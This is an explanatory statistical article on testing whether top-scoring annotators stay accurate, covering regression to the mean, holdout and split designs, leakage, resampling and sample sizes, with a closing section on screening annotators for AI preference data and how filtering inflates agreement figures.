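The table shows what would happen to the 200 annotators if they judged new items of the same kind and difficulty for four months. In the drift case, everyone loses a point of accuracy each month after the first. The last case assumes people have good and bad spells, so each group's distance from the average shrinks by a tenth every month.

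| Cause | Group | Test | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression only | Top tenth | 93% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Regression only | Bottom tenth | 67% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Regression and drift | Top tenth | 93% | 86% | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| Regression and drift | Bottom tenth | 67% | 74% | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| Regression and passing spells | Top tenth | 93% | 86% | 85% | 85% | 84% |
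| Regression and passing spells | Bottom tenth | 67% | 74% | 75% | 75% | 76% |

The drop from 93% to 86% is the same in every case, so the selection score doesn't help detect drift. An employer should leave it out and look for a trend from month 1 onwards, because including it would make even steady raters appear to be getting worse.

A slow decline among the top scorers doesn't prove that raters in general are getting worse. Some top scorers will have taken the test during a good spell, and their lead will fade as it ends. The average of the lowest-scoring tenth shows the difference, because it rises if people are coming out of bad spells and falls if everyone is getting worse. Employers who dismiss the low scorers can't make this comparison.

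They also need plenty of gold items. If the 20 chosen annotators each judge 50 gold items a month, the change in their average accuracy between months 1 and 4 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a real 3-point decline would be barely detectable. For a single annotator, the standard error is about 7 points, which is too large to detect a 3-point decline.

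## How can you test whether top raters persist?

To find out whether top raters stay on top, an organisation has to score them again on items that weren't used to choose them, and score some of the people it rejected on the same items. Luck from the first round can still affect the second score in ways that are easy to miss.

### The basic design

1. Fix the selection rule before seeing any scores, for example "the 20 highest scorers, with ties broken at random". This stops anyone from moving the cutoff to let in a favourite or drop a doubtful case.
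2. Score every candidate on the selection set, and keep the scores of those who fail. Without them, nobody can estimate the test's reliability or predict how far the top scorers should fall.
3. Apply the rule and choose the raters.
4. Give the chosen raters and a random sample of the rest the same holdout items over the same weeks. If the new items are harder, both groups will do worse, so difficulty can't be mistaken for a loss of skill. Drawing the sample at random stops anyone from picking weak people for comparison.
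5. Don't tell raters which group they are in, and give both groups the same pay, training and instructions. People who hear that they are the elite may try harder, which would make the selection look better than it was.

The main result is the gap in accuracy between the two groups on the holdout set. In the running example of 200 annotators and 50 gold items, the 20 chosen annotators should average about 86% on new items and the others about 79%. If all 200 were equally accurate, both groups would average 80%.

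The top raters can beat the average of the rest without being unusually accurate. If 180 annotators have a true accuracy of 82% and the other 20 have 60%, the top 20 will almost certainly all come from the 180. They will beat the average of the rest by more than 2 points, although they are no better than 160 of them. A second control group of people who just missed the cutoff would reveal this. It would be especially useful in fields like economic forecasting, where bad forecasters were easier to identify than good ones.

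### What goes wrong without new items

Shanks describes the basic mistake as using one measurement both to pick a group and to describe it. Researchers who study unconscious learning often pick people who seem unaware of a pattern, then check whether those people have learned it anyway. Shanks lists more than 25 studies that selected people or trials this way, none of which considered regression to the mean.

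Shanks checked for the problem in data from 40 people who had tried to say which quarter of a screen held a hidden letter. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the first half of the test, 14 people scored 25% or less, which would normally count as having no awareness of the pattern. In the second half, nine of them improved, two got worse, and the group's average rose by 8 points. The average for people who had scored at least 35% in the first half fell by 8 points.

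The same thing happened in reverse, as people with low scores in the second half had done about 10 points better in the first. Employers who have scored everyone on both sets can use this symmetry to check for drift. Suppose all 200 annotators lose 2 points of true accuracy between the selection set and the holdout set. The top tenth on the selection set will score about 9 points lower on the holdout set, while the top tenth on the holdout set will have scored only about 5 points lower on the selection set. If the two sets are equally hard, half the difference between those two figures is the 2-point drift.

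Forecasting research may contain the same mistake. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares the top and bottom 500 forecasters on Good Judgment Open and reports that the differences between them persisted over the years. It appears to have ranked people on their average score across those same years. If so, some of the persistence is automatic. If 200 people guess 20 coin flips a year for four years, the 20 with the best totals will average about 60% correct, both overall and in each year, so they will look consistently good.

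### Ways of splitting the items

An organisation that already has plenty of scored items can split them into a selection set and a holdout set. The best split depends on what the organisation wants to know.

| Split | What it estimates | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves | How repeatable scores are within one period | A single split may be unrepresentative |
| Many random splits, averaged | The same, with less luck | The same answer may end up in both halves |
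| Cross-validation | How accurate people chosen by this rule would be on similar items | Someone may choose the raters once, using all the items |
| Earlier items to choose, later items to test | How well the selection lasts | Someone may move the dividing line after seeing the later scores |

Random halves and time splits can give quite different reliability estimates. Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues (2021) compared them on computer tasks from psychology in *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability*. In one task, people had to press a key unless they got a signal to stop. Comparing the first half of the session with the second gave a reliability of 0.74, while random halves gave 0.90. Each random half contains early and late items, so tiredness and practice affect both halves about equally. Random halves are therefore good for estimating how noisy a test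 is, but they can't show whether accuracy lasts.

An apparent change over time may be a change in the items. In another of the tasks, different symbols appeared in different parts of the session, and comparing the first and second halves gave a reliability of 0.84. When Pronk and colleagues split each symbol's trials separately, so that both halves contained all the symbols, the reliability rose to 0.91. An odd–even split can have the same problem. In a task that alternated between two kinds of trial, it put one kind in each half and gave a reliability of 0.76, compared with 0.89 when both halves had the same mix.

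Averaging the results of many random splits keeps the estimate from depending on any one split. Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024), in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, needed around 5,400 splits for a stable figure with 30 people, 256 trials each and a complicated score, which a computer can run quickly. With few items, it can try every split, since there are only 462 ways to divide 11 questions into five and six. But more splits don't reduce the uncertainty from having few raters or few items, because every split uses the same answers.

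Pronk and colleagues recommended a version that draws each half with replacement, so that each is as long as the full test. Kahveci and colleagues found that this strongly overestimates reliability. The same answer can land in both halves, and then its luck counts as agreement. If R is the true reliability of a percent-correct score, the method will give roughly

1 / (2 − R)

The formula would give about 0.5 for the coin-flip guessers, whose true reliability is 0, and 0.64 instead of 0.44 for the 200 annotators. The error is easy to miss on a reliable test. With a true reliability of 0.90 the formula gives 0.91, which is what Pronk and colleagues found for the stop-signal task.

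Cross-validation makes better use of a limited number of gold items. With 100 items, an organisation can make five groups of 20, called folds. It sets one fold aside, chooses the top raters on the other 80 items, and scores those raters on the 20 it set aside. It repeats this for the other four folds and averages the five results. For the 200 annotators, the average should be a little under 87%, close to the true accuracy of a group chosen on all 100 items.

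The organisation has to choose the top raters again for each fold. If it chooses once on all 100 items and then averages that group's scores across the folds, it will get their original score of 91%. Choosing again will give slightly different people each time, so cross-validation tests the selection rule and can't show which individuals will stay accurate.

To test whether the rule would work on a different pool of people, which none of these splits does, an organisation needs new raters as well as new items. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, developed short sets of reasoning tests for spotting good forecasters. They used a second, independent dataset to check that the scores were related to forecasting accuracy.

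### Choosing the worst performers in "Blind Insight"

In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) used one part of a test to look for people with no ability at a task. They used the rest to check whether those people were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Looking for top raters is the reverse, but the statistical problem is the same.

The 450 students in the study memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether each of 60 or 64 new strings followed them. Scott and colleagues measured accuracy by d′, which is 0 for someone who can't tell the two kinds of string apart and rises with ability. Students who scored 0 or less on the first half of the trials averaged 0.20 on the second half, significantly above zero, so many of them had some ability and had been unlucky on the first half.

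Scott and colleagues then selected people based on the first three-quarters of the trials. The 33 people selected averaged −0.06 on the last quarter, which was not significantly different from zero. They still tended to know when they were wrong, getting 50% right when they had some confidence and 42% when they said they were guessing.

The second attempt worked partly because the longer selection set was more reliable. Accuracy also fell over the session, probably because the incorrect strings interfered with people's memory of the correct ones. Scott and colleagues deliberately used this decline instead of splitting the items randomly. Regression to the mean should have raised the later scores of the low-scoring group they chose, while the decline would have lowered them, so the two effects partly cancelled. For top raters, both effects would lower later scores, so a time split without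 a control group would exaggerate regression.

They also switched to the three-quarter split after seeing the later trials, and it left only 15 or 16 trials per person for the final measurement. The 95% interval for the group's average ran from −0.29 to 0.18, just short of the 0.20 that had ruled out the first attempt. A further analysis favoured zero over the level of ability found in the other students, but a new group of students, split at three-quarters from the start, would give a cleaner test.

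### How answers leak between the two sets

Leakage happens when information from the holdout set affects the choice of raters, or when luck from the selection set affects the holdout scores. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) warns that leakage can happen even if nobody trains a forecasting model on the test data, because choosing thresholds, features or regions by their results on the test set also inflates a model's apparent skill.

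Choosing a selection rule by its holdout score also makes the rule look better than it is. Suppose all 200 annotators are equally accurate, and an employer tries ten rules for picking 20 of them, such as the highest overall scores, the highest scores on hard items, or the fastest accurate workers. Each chosen rater judges 50 holdout items. If the ten groups don't overlap, the best group will beat the pool's average by about 2 points through luck alone. The employer should compare rules by cross-validation within the selection set and use the holdout set only once, at the end.

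Items can be related without being identical. Two forecasting questions about the same election may both depend on one surprise, and ten AI answers to the same prompt may contain the same mistake. If related items are split between the two sets, a lucky guess in the first will make a rater look accurate in the second too. Keeping related items in the same set prevents this.

Leakage can also come through the answer key. When a panel's majority vote decides the right answer, each rater's vote helps decide whether that rater was right. If all five members of a panel guess on a yes-or-no item, each will agree with the majority 69% of the time. That falls to 50% if the other four decide the answer and break ties by a coin toss. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) avoids the problem by rebuilding the answer key for each rater without that person's ratings. Its short screening test correctly classified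 16 of 20 raters as reliable or unreliable on a longer task, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Experts who don't know which raters were chosen should set the answers for the holdout set. If the key comes only from the chosen raters, they may share a misunderstanding, and their wrong answers will then be scored as correct and the control group's correct answers as wrong. Leaving out a rater's own vote doesn't prevent this, because the other chosen raters may have made the same mistake.

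### Could it all be luck?

A simulation can show what the results would look like if nobody were better than anyone else. The steps are:

1. Give each simulated rater the same chance of being right on a given item, equal to the share of real raters who got it right.
2. Give them the same number of items as the real raters, with the same gaps where people skipped some.
3. Choose the top scorers by the real rule, and score them and a control group on the simulated holdout set.
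4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often luck produces a gap as large as the real one.

You can also shuffle the real answers to each item among the people who answered it, for much the same purpose. D'Agostino and colleagues used a similar test on economists.

You don't need a computer for some simple results. If 200 raters are equally accurate, an average of two of the top 20 on the selection set will also be in the top 20 on the holdout set. Five or more will repeat about 3% of the time, and six or more less than 1% of the time. If reliability is 0.44, as in the running example, about six should repeat.

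Counting repeats loses information, because someone who slips from 20th to 21st counts the same as someone who slips to last. In the running example, fewer than five people would repeat in about one test in four, and those tests would miss a real difference. The organisation would almost always detect the difference if it scored everyone on the holdout set and compared the average of the chosen 20 with that of the other 180.

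You can rule out equal accuracy from the selection scores alone. In simulations where all 200 annotators have a true accuracy of 80%, the standard deviation of their scores on 50 equally hard items is between 5.1 and 6.2 points 95% of the time. In the running example, it is 7.5 points. But a few very poor raters could widen the spread, so a wide spread doesn't show that the top scorers are better than the middle of the pool.

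### Unequal items and missing people

Sometimes raters can't all judge the same items, particularly when forecasters pick their own questions. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, dealt with this by standardising scores within each question, so that a forecaster got credit only for doing better than others who answered it.

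Standardising scores can hide persistence if the comparison group changes. Suppose equal numbers of chosen and control raters judge the holdout set, and average 86% and 79% respectively. The chosen raters lead the joint average of 82.5% by only 3.5 points, but they lead the original pool by about 6. The average should give the control group's scores nine times the weight of the chosen raters' scores, because the control group represents 180 people and there are only 20 chosen raters.

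Item response models handle unequal items in more detail. A common version gives the chance of a right answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the item separates strong raters from weak ones. With a = 1, a rater whose ability is 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The model can therefore recognise that a rater who went from easy items to hard ones has not become worse. To test persistence, analysts should estimate each person's ability separately from the selection set and the holdout set. A single estimate from both would put the same luck on both sides of the comparison.

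People who leave are a harder problem, because the chosen raters who stay may be the ones who are doing well. Mellers and colleagues lost 7% of their forecasters in the first year and 3% in the second, too few to change the averages much, but an annotation project could lose far more. The safest approach is to try to get holdout scores from everyone in both groups, including those who have stopped working, and to count each person in their original group. Replacements don't belong in either group.

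If some scores are still missing, an analyst can check how much they could change the result. For example, if 16 of 20 chosen raters average 87% and the other four have left, the analyst can assume that those four would have averaged 79%, the same as the control group. The chosen group's average then drops to 85.4%. If the conclusion still holds, the missing scores probably don't affect it.

### Separating skill from elite status

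The Good Judgment Project moved all its top scorers into elite teams, which makes it hard to separate their skill from the effects of elite status. To separate the two, an organisation could choose 20 of its 40 top scorers at random, give them the elite team and the title, and leave the other 20 in ordinary conditions. Comparing these two groups would measure the effect of elite status, and comparing the 20 in ordinary conditions with the control group would measure how much of the skill lasted.

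If everyone above the cutoff has already been promoted, an analyst can compare people just above it with people just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups had nearly the same scores, so they should be about equally skilled, and any jump in later accuracy at the cutoff is probably due to the promotion. In the running example, people who got 45 and 44 of the 50 items right have expected true accuracies less than one percentage point apart.

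The method assumes that skill doesn't jump at the cutoff. This seems reasonable for superforecasters. One of them, in a comment on the LessWrong post *are superforecasters a real phenomenon*, doubts that there is a sharp break at the top 2%. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) used regression discontinuity on data from the same forecasting tournament and found that teamwork itself improved accuracy. This supports the suspicion that elite teams account for some of the superforecasters' later success.

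Small pools have too few people near the cutoff for this comparison. Of the 200 annotators, about nine would get exactly 45 right and 12 would get exactly 44. With 50 holdout items each, the comparison could reliably detect only a jump of nearly 8 points or more. Fitting a line to the scores on each side of the cutoff uses more people, but the result then depends on whether the line has the right shape.

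### How many raters and items?

One way to measure persistence is to correlate everyone's selection scores with their holdout scores. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level (two-sided), the number of raters needed is about

3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This gives 47 raters for a correlation of 0.4 and 194 for a correlation of 0.2. With too few raters, failing to find a correlation is weak evidence that none exists. Shanks gives the example of an experiment that found a correlation of 0.14 between two measures, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.62, which is too wide to show that the measures were unrelated.

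These figures apply to a sample of the whole pool. Raters in the chosen group all had similar first scores, which weakens the correlation between their first and second scores. In the running example, the expected correlation is 0.44 in the full pool but only about 0.20 among the top tenth. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 would take 194 chosen raters, which requires a pool of about 1,900. An employer with 20 chosen raters can learn whether the group is still ahead of the rest of the pool, but has little chance of learning whether the ranking within the group reflects real differences in accuracy.

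Comparing the chosen group with a control group needs fewer people. In the running example, 20 raters in each group and 50 holdout items would be enough to detect the expected gap of more than 6 points. Shorter tests with smaller groups can detect only much larger gaps. If *SafeTutors* had given ten new items to the 24 crowd workers who passed its test and the nine who failed, it could have reliably detected only a gap of about 14 points or more. Atanasov and colleagues point out that studies with fewer forecasters may need a lower threshold for elite status; with 100 forecasters, the top 2% is two people.

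It is also easy to overestimate how much information the holdout set contains. If 20 raters judge the same 50 items, there are 1,000 judgements, but they aren't independent. A hard item lowers all 20 raters' scores, and a weak rater makes mistakes on many items. The variance of the overall average is

rater variance / 20 + item variance / 50 + leftover variance / 1,000

Suppose the raters average 86%, their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points, and item difficulty has a standard deviation of 15. In squared points, the three terms are 16/20 = 0.8 for raters, 225/50 = 4.5 for items and 963/1,000 = 1.0 for the remaining variation. They add up to 6.3, so the standard error of the average is 2.5 points. If each of the 1,000 judgements came from a different rater on a different item, the standard error would be 1.1 points, so the actual judgements estimate the average about as precisely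 as 190 independent ones would.

Most of the uncertainty comes from having just 50 items, so adding raters hardly helps. With 100 raters and 50 items the standard error would still be 2.2 points, whereas with 20 raters and 100 items it would be 1.9. Item difficulty matters much less for the gap between two groups that judge the same items, because a hard item lowers both averages.

### Resampling raters and items

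A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and measuring how much the result varies. Resampling single judgements would treat all 1,000 as independent and give the misleading standard error of 1.1. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, recommends resampling raters and items separately, then keeping the selected raters' judgements of the selected items. If a rater is drawn twice and an item three times, that rater's judgement of that item enters the new sample six times (*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, 2018).

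No bootstrap is exactly right for this kind of data. Owen's gives a standard error of slightly under 3 points in this example, compared with the true 2.5, so its intervals are somewhat too wide. Redrawing single ratings instead can be far worse. In a set of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, it would understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends Owen's method to more than two factors, so an analyst could redraw days as well as raters and items.

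Redrawing the raters is right for an organisation that wants to know how well its selection rule works in general. If it only cares about the 20 people it has already chosen, it can keep them fixed and redraw the items.

### A worked analysis

Suppose the organisation with 200 annotators fixes its rule in advance, scores everyone on 50 gold items and chooses the top 20. The top 20 average 93%, and the other 180 average 78.5%. The organisation then mixes 50 new gold items into the ordinary work of the top 20 and of 40 people drawn at random from the rest. Nobody knows which group they are in. The results below are invented but typical of what the model predicts.

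| Group | Selection set | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen 20 | 93% | 85.5% |
| Control group (40 of the other 180) | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Gap | 14.5 points | 6 points |

The chosen raters kept about 41% of their lead, close to the 44% that Kelley's formula predicts from the test's reliability, so we don't need to assume that they became careless. The small rise in the control group also fits this explanation, because rejected candidates were slightly unlucky on average.

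The 6-point gap has a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points when resampling both raters and items, and about 2.5 to 9.5 points when resampling only raters. The narrower interval is reasonable if no items particularly favour one group, but the wider one is safer to publish. In simulations where all 200 raters are equally accurate, a 6-point gap occurs by chance less than once in 10,000 runs.

Now suppose two of the 20 chosen raters had left and the 85.5% is the average of the remaining 18. If those two would have scored the same as the control group, the chosen group's average would be 84.9% and the gap between the groups would be 5.4 points. The selection worked, but the organisation should plan for errors on about 15% of items.

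A published account should give both groups' scores on both sets, with intervals, and the numbers of people tested and chosen. It should also include who left, who set the gold answers, and when the organisation fixed its selection rule. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* asks forecasters to describe exactly how they separated their training and test data, and to disclose any choices they made using the test data. For raters, that means listing every cutoff or scoring method anyone tried after seeing the holdout scores, including those that made no difference.

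## What does this mean for choosing people to label preference data?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to compare answers and say which is better, then train models on these choices, which are called preference data. Testing whether the best of these annotators stay accurate on new items requires somebody to know which answer is better. For many comparisons nobody does, so developers often pick annotators who agree with the company's researchers or with one another.

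### From choices to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used preference data to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

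1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that an annotator will prefer it is 73%, and with a two-point lead the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Annotators' mistakes can therefore affect the answers that every user gets. One ranking mistake can also mislabel several pairs, since an annotator who ranks the best of nine answers last gets eight pairs wrong.

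### How OpenAI screened its annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers by quality. They also scored candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts out of 7, and asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The final choice was subjective, with rough cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for writing.

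If the test had 40 comparisons, someone who agrees with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run would score at least 75% about three times in ten.

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. These annotators agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group's 72.6 ± 1.5%. This might suggest that the screening was useless.

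But the test selected people for agreeing with researchers and noticing sensitive content, and the comparison doesn't measure either. People who notice more possible harms may also disagree more about how much those harms matter. The two groups may have judged different answers, and annotators agree more when one answer is obviously better. The suppliers may also have removed the weakest workers from both groups beforehand. Still, people who never took the test reached a normal level of agreement, so agreement of 73% doesn't prove that a screen worked. OpenAI could have tested its screen by checking how often each group agreed with the researchers on new prompts.

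To check how much their reward models depended on particular annotators, the researchers split the annotators into five groups, trained models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of those of the group left out, so most of what they learned applied to other annotators too. But all five groups seem to have come from the screened team, so the result doesn't show whether people who failed the screening would have made similar choices.

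### What developers disclose now

Large developers have become less open about how they collect human feedback. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions, including how each company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. The documents mostly described the annotators' tasks and gave few details of how the companies chose or trained them. This may be partly because developers increasingly get preference data from AI models.

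Papers that release datasets and smaller models tend to give more detail. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, 70 people applied to be annotators, and the team chose among them partly by how well they matched gold-standard ratings. Those chosen then rated and ranked 100 gold items, and only people who agreed closely enough with the experts could start work. A second test like this screens out some applicants who passed the first by luck, but because it also selects people by their scores, the scores of those who pass are still a little too high.

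*PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests AI judges of very long videos, selected workers by their records, requiring at least 1,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk, an approval rate of at least 95%, and Amazon's "Masters" qualification. A good record is only a weak guarantee of effort, since nearly a third of the highly rated workers Zhang and colleagues tested failed an attention check. *PlaylistEval* also made 10% of the samples trivial questions and discarded all the ratings of anyone who failed this check. If one wrong answer counts as failing, a careful worker who gets 1% of trivial questions wrong would have about a 40% chance of failing over 50 questions.

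*UniSRM* (2026), a paper on a reward model for speech, excluded only annotators who consistently failed gold items or behaved oddly, for example by always choosing the item on the left. Other annotators then redid the excluded annotators' work.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a stricter process. Annotators completed ten training tasks, and attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in that phase. Later they had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors read the explanations. The project removed more than 350 people for repeatedly failing checks. Written reasons suit preference data because an annotator can give a good reason for an unpopular choice.

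Comparisons of the same annotators' entrance scores and later scores seem to be as rare here as in other annotation work.

### Twice as many wrong labels

In the example of 200 annotators, the chosen 20 scored 93% on the test, but their expected accuracy on new items was only 86%. If they label 10,000 comparisons that have a right answer, about 1,400 labels will be wrong, twice the 700 that a team would expect from the test scores.

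The harm depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose annotators choose the worse of two answers 7% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices will put the better answer about 2.6 points ahead. With 14% errors, the lead shrinks to about 1.8 points, but the better answer still comes first. Collecting more labels can make up for random errors, and so can having several people vote on each comparison. Detecting a slight preference for one style of answer would take about 43% more labels at 86% accuracy than at 93%.

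Extra labels don't help if the errors all go the same way. If annotators tend to choose a confident answer over a correct one, the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores.

Wrong labels also make it harder to judge the reward model. Suppose a model picks the better answer 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the annotators'. If the labels are 86% accurate, the model will match them only 79% of the time. A team that believes the labels are 93% accurate would then estimate the model's accuracy at only 83%, and might waste effort trying to fix it.

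Low agreement between annotators can be an early sign of inaccurate labels. Two people who are each right 93% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, should agree on 87% of comparisons. If they are each right only 86% of the time, they should agree on 76%. A team that sees the lower figure should suspect that its labels are worse than planned, although differences in taste could also explain it.

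*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers some evidence that better labels lead to better reward models. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also had notes written by a language model, with guidance on what to look for. For the third, they followed the full procedure, which let them use search engines and advanced AI models. All three sets of labels improved the reward model. The gain was smallest with no help, 1.1 points with the notes, and 3.2 points with the full procedure.

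Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so differences between the sets might explain part of the smaller gain but are unlikely to explain the larger one. The experiment didn't measure the error rate in the labels, and the AI models may have supplied knowledge that the annotators lacked. But the same people did the annotation throughout, so a team can improve its labels a good deal without selecting annotators.

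### Does agreement predict accuracy?

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training on human feedback, lists two standard ways to screen annotators: by how often they agree with one another and by how often they agree with experts. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out when agreement with other people predicts accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their chances of being right are p and q, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they agree is

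pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose we measure how often two candidates agree with a colleague who is right 80% of the time. A candidate with a true accuracy of 90% will agree with the colleague 74% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 70% will agree 62% of the time. The more accurate candidate agrees more often as long as the colleague is right more than half the time, and less often if the colleague is usually wrong.

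Comparing each person with one colleague ranks people less reliably than gold items do, because a 20-point difference in accuracy became a 12-point difference in agreement. For the 200 annotators, using one colleague's labels instead of gold labels would cut the reliability of a 50-item test from 0.44 to about 0.22. Comparing each person with the whole pool avoids most of this loss, because other people's unrelated mistakes average out.

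Kurvers and colleagues then tested the idea on real judgements, measuring each person's average agreement with everyone else:

| Judges | Cases | Rank correlation of agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 Good Judgment Project forecasters | 94 events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

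These correlations probably overstate how well agreement predicts accuracy on new cases. A lucky guess usually makes someone both right and closer to the majority, which raises both measures at once. Kurvers and colleagues therefore also chose people by their agreement on some cases and measured their accuracy on others. The chosen people were still substantially more accurate than average, and 20 to 30 cases were enough to identify them. The judges in all four datasets differed a lot in accuracy, which makes the best ones easier to identify. If annotators were more similar in accuracy, more cases would be needed.

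The study of 175 people forecasting 11 events gives an idea of how much the correlation can fall on new questions. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, scored each forecast as if the crowd's average probability were the true one. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 75% chance. A forecast of 85% will have a Brier score of 0.045 if the event happens and 1.445 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 75% and 25% gives 0.395. A forecast of 75% gets 0.375, the best possible score, so forecasters do best by matching the crowd.

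This crowd-based score had a correlation of 0.66 with real accuracy on the same 11 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation fell to 0.43 when they used scores from five or six questions to predict accuracy on the others. For a simpler measure of distance from the crowd, it fell to 0.44. Some of the fall comes from removing luck that affected both the score and accuracy, and some from using only half as many questions. The crowd-based score still predicted accuracy on new questions almost as well as past accuracy did. For the 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, who had answered more questions, the correlation fell less, from 0.69 on the same questions to 0.60 on new ones.

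The chosen forecasters did well mainly because they seldom made large errors. The person closest to the crowd was the same in every round, so the researchers checked whether the benefit came from one exceptional forecaster. The benefit remained when they picked people at random from the 50 closest to the crowd.

### When people agree for the wrong reasons

In the data that Kurvers and colleagues studied, people who agreed more with others were more accurate only on cases where the majority was right. Selecting for agreement can therefore produce a team that does well overall but is no better than other teams on the cases that mislead most people. Kurvers and colleagues also warn that the method can fail if subgroups differ in how their errors are related, though they found no sign of this in their data.

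The crowd workers whom Zhang and colleagues selected agreed well with one another, but their ratings showed almost no correlation with those of experts, though the margin of error was very wide. When three researchers rated the same 40 summaries that the workers had rated in the endurance test, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the best-matched pair of workers. Someone choosing raters by mutual agreement could therefore have picked the workers over the researchers.

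Testing annotators again on new items doesn't solve this, because a shared bias can last as long as a skill. People who all favour long answers will agree on the next batch too, whether or not they are right.

Selecting for agreement can also remove people whose preferences are legitimate but uncommon. Suppose 160 of the 200 annotators like brief answers and 40 like thorough ones. They take a test of 50 comparisons, of which 45 have a right answer and five depend only on how much detail the reader wants. Even if both groups are equally accurate on the 45, the 20 people who agree most with everyone else will usually include nobody who likes thorough answers. If taste played no part, about four of the 20 would. Selecting for agreement with researchers would have a similar effect if the researchers also liked brief answers.

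*Diverging Preferences* (2024) treats many such disagreements as real differences in what people want, not as mistakes. Chalkidis worries that training on current preference data could flatten cultural differences. The people who supply the data may already be an unusual group. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

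However, some answers really are better than others. If an answer contains a false claim, or runs to 300 words when the user asked for 100, an annotator who misses this has made a mistake rather than expressed a minority view. People can agree closely about such faults. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), pairs of annotators judging whether answers followed instructions agreed 92% of the time before discussing their differences. The kappa was only 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, probably because most judgements gave the same verdict.

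Developers can also tell annotators what to look for, so that one answer is better even when the choice would otherwise be a matter of taste. For example, a person who likes long answers can still judge which of two answers is more concise. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gives each comparison a written criterion, and its team dropped 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific.

A screening test for raters should use comparisons that have a defensible right answer. It can't show whose taste is better, so teams need to decide separately whose preferences the model should reflect.

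### Agreement after the disagreements have gone

Agreement figures can be high because a team has discarded the ratings that disagreed. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of ratings of AI answers, up to five people rated each answer, and the team kept only the three ratings that agreed most. The supplier also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. After the project had excluded about half of its annotations in all, agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, was 0.706.

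Keeping only the closest three of five ratings would produce high agreement even from guesses. If five people answer a yes-or-no question at random, at least three must give the same answer, so the three kept will always agree. With five random ratings on a five-point scale, keeping the closest three gives a kappa of about 0.82, using the version that penalises large differences more, as *HelpSteer2* does. The *HelpSteer2* annotators were surely not guessing, and some answers had fewer than five ratings, so filtering probably inflated their figure less than this. But a kappa of 0.706 after such filtering is little evidence that they agreed. *Diverging Preferences* reports 0.389 for the same dataset. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but filtering could easily explain much of the difference.

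*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also kept the three annotations that agreed most, out of three to five. *Omni-Reward* removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus, and reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. If the team calculated alpha after removing those samples, the figure is higher than the annotators' actual agreement.

Filtering can also make an AI judge look better. *UniSRM* kept only the pairs where most annotators chose the same answer as Google's Gemini model. Anyone who used these pairs to test that version of Gemini against human judgement would find perfect agreement.

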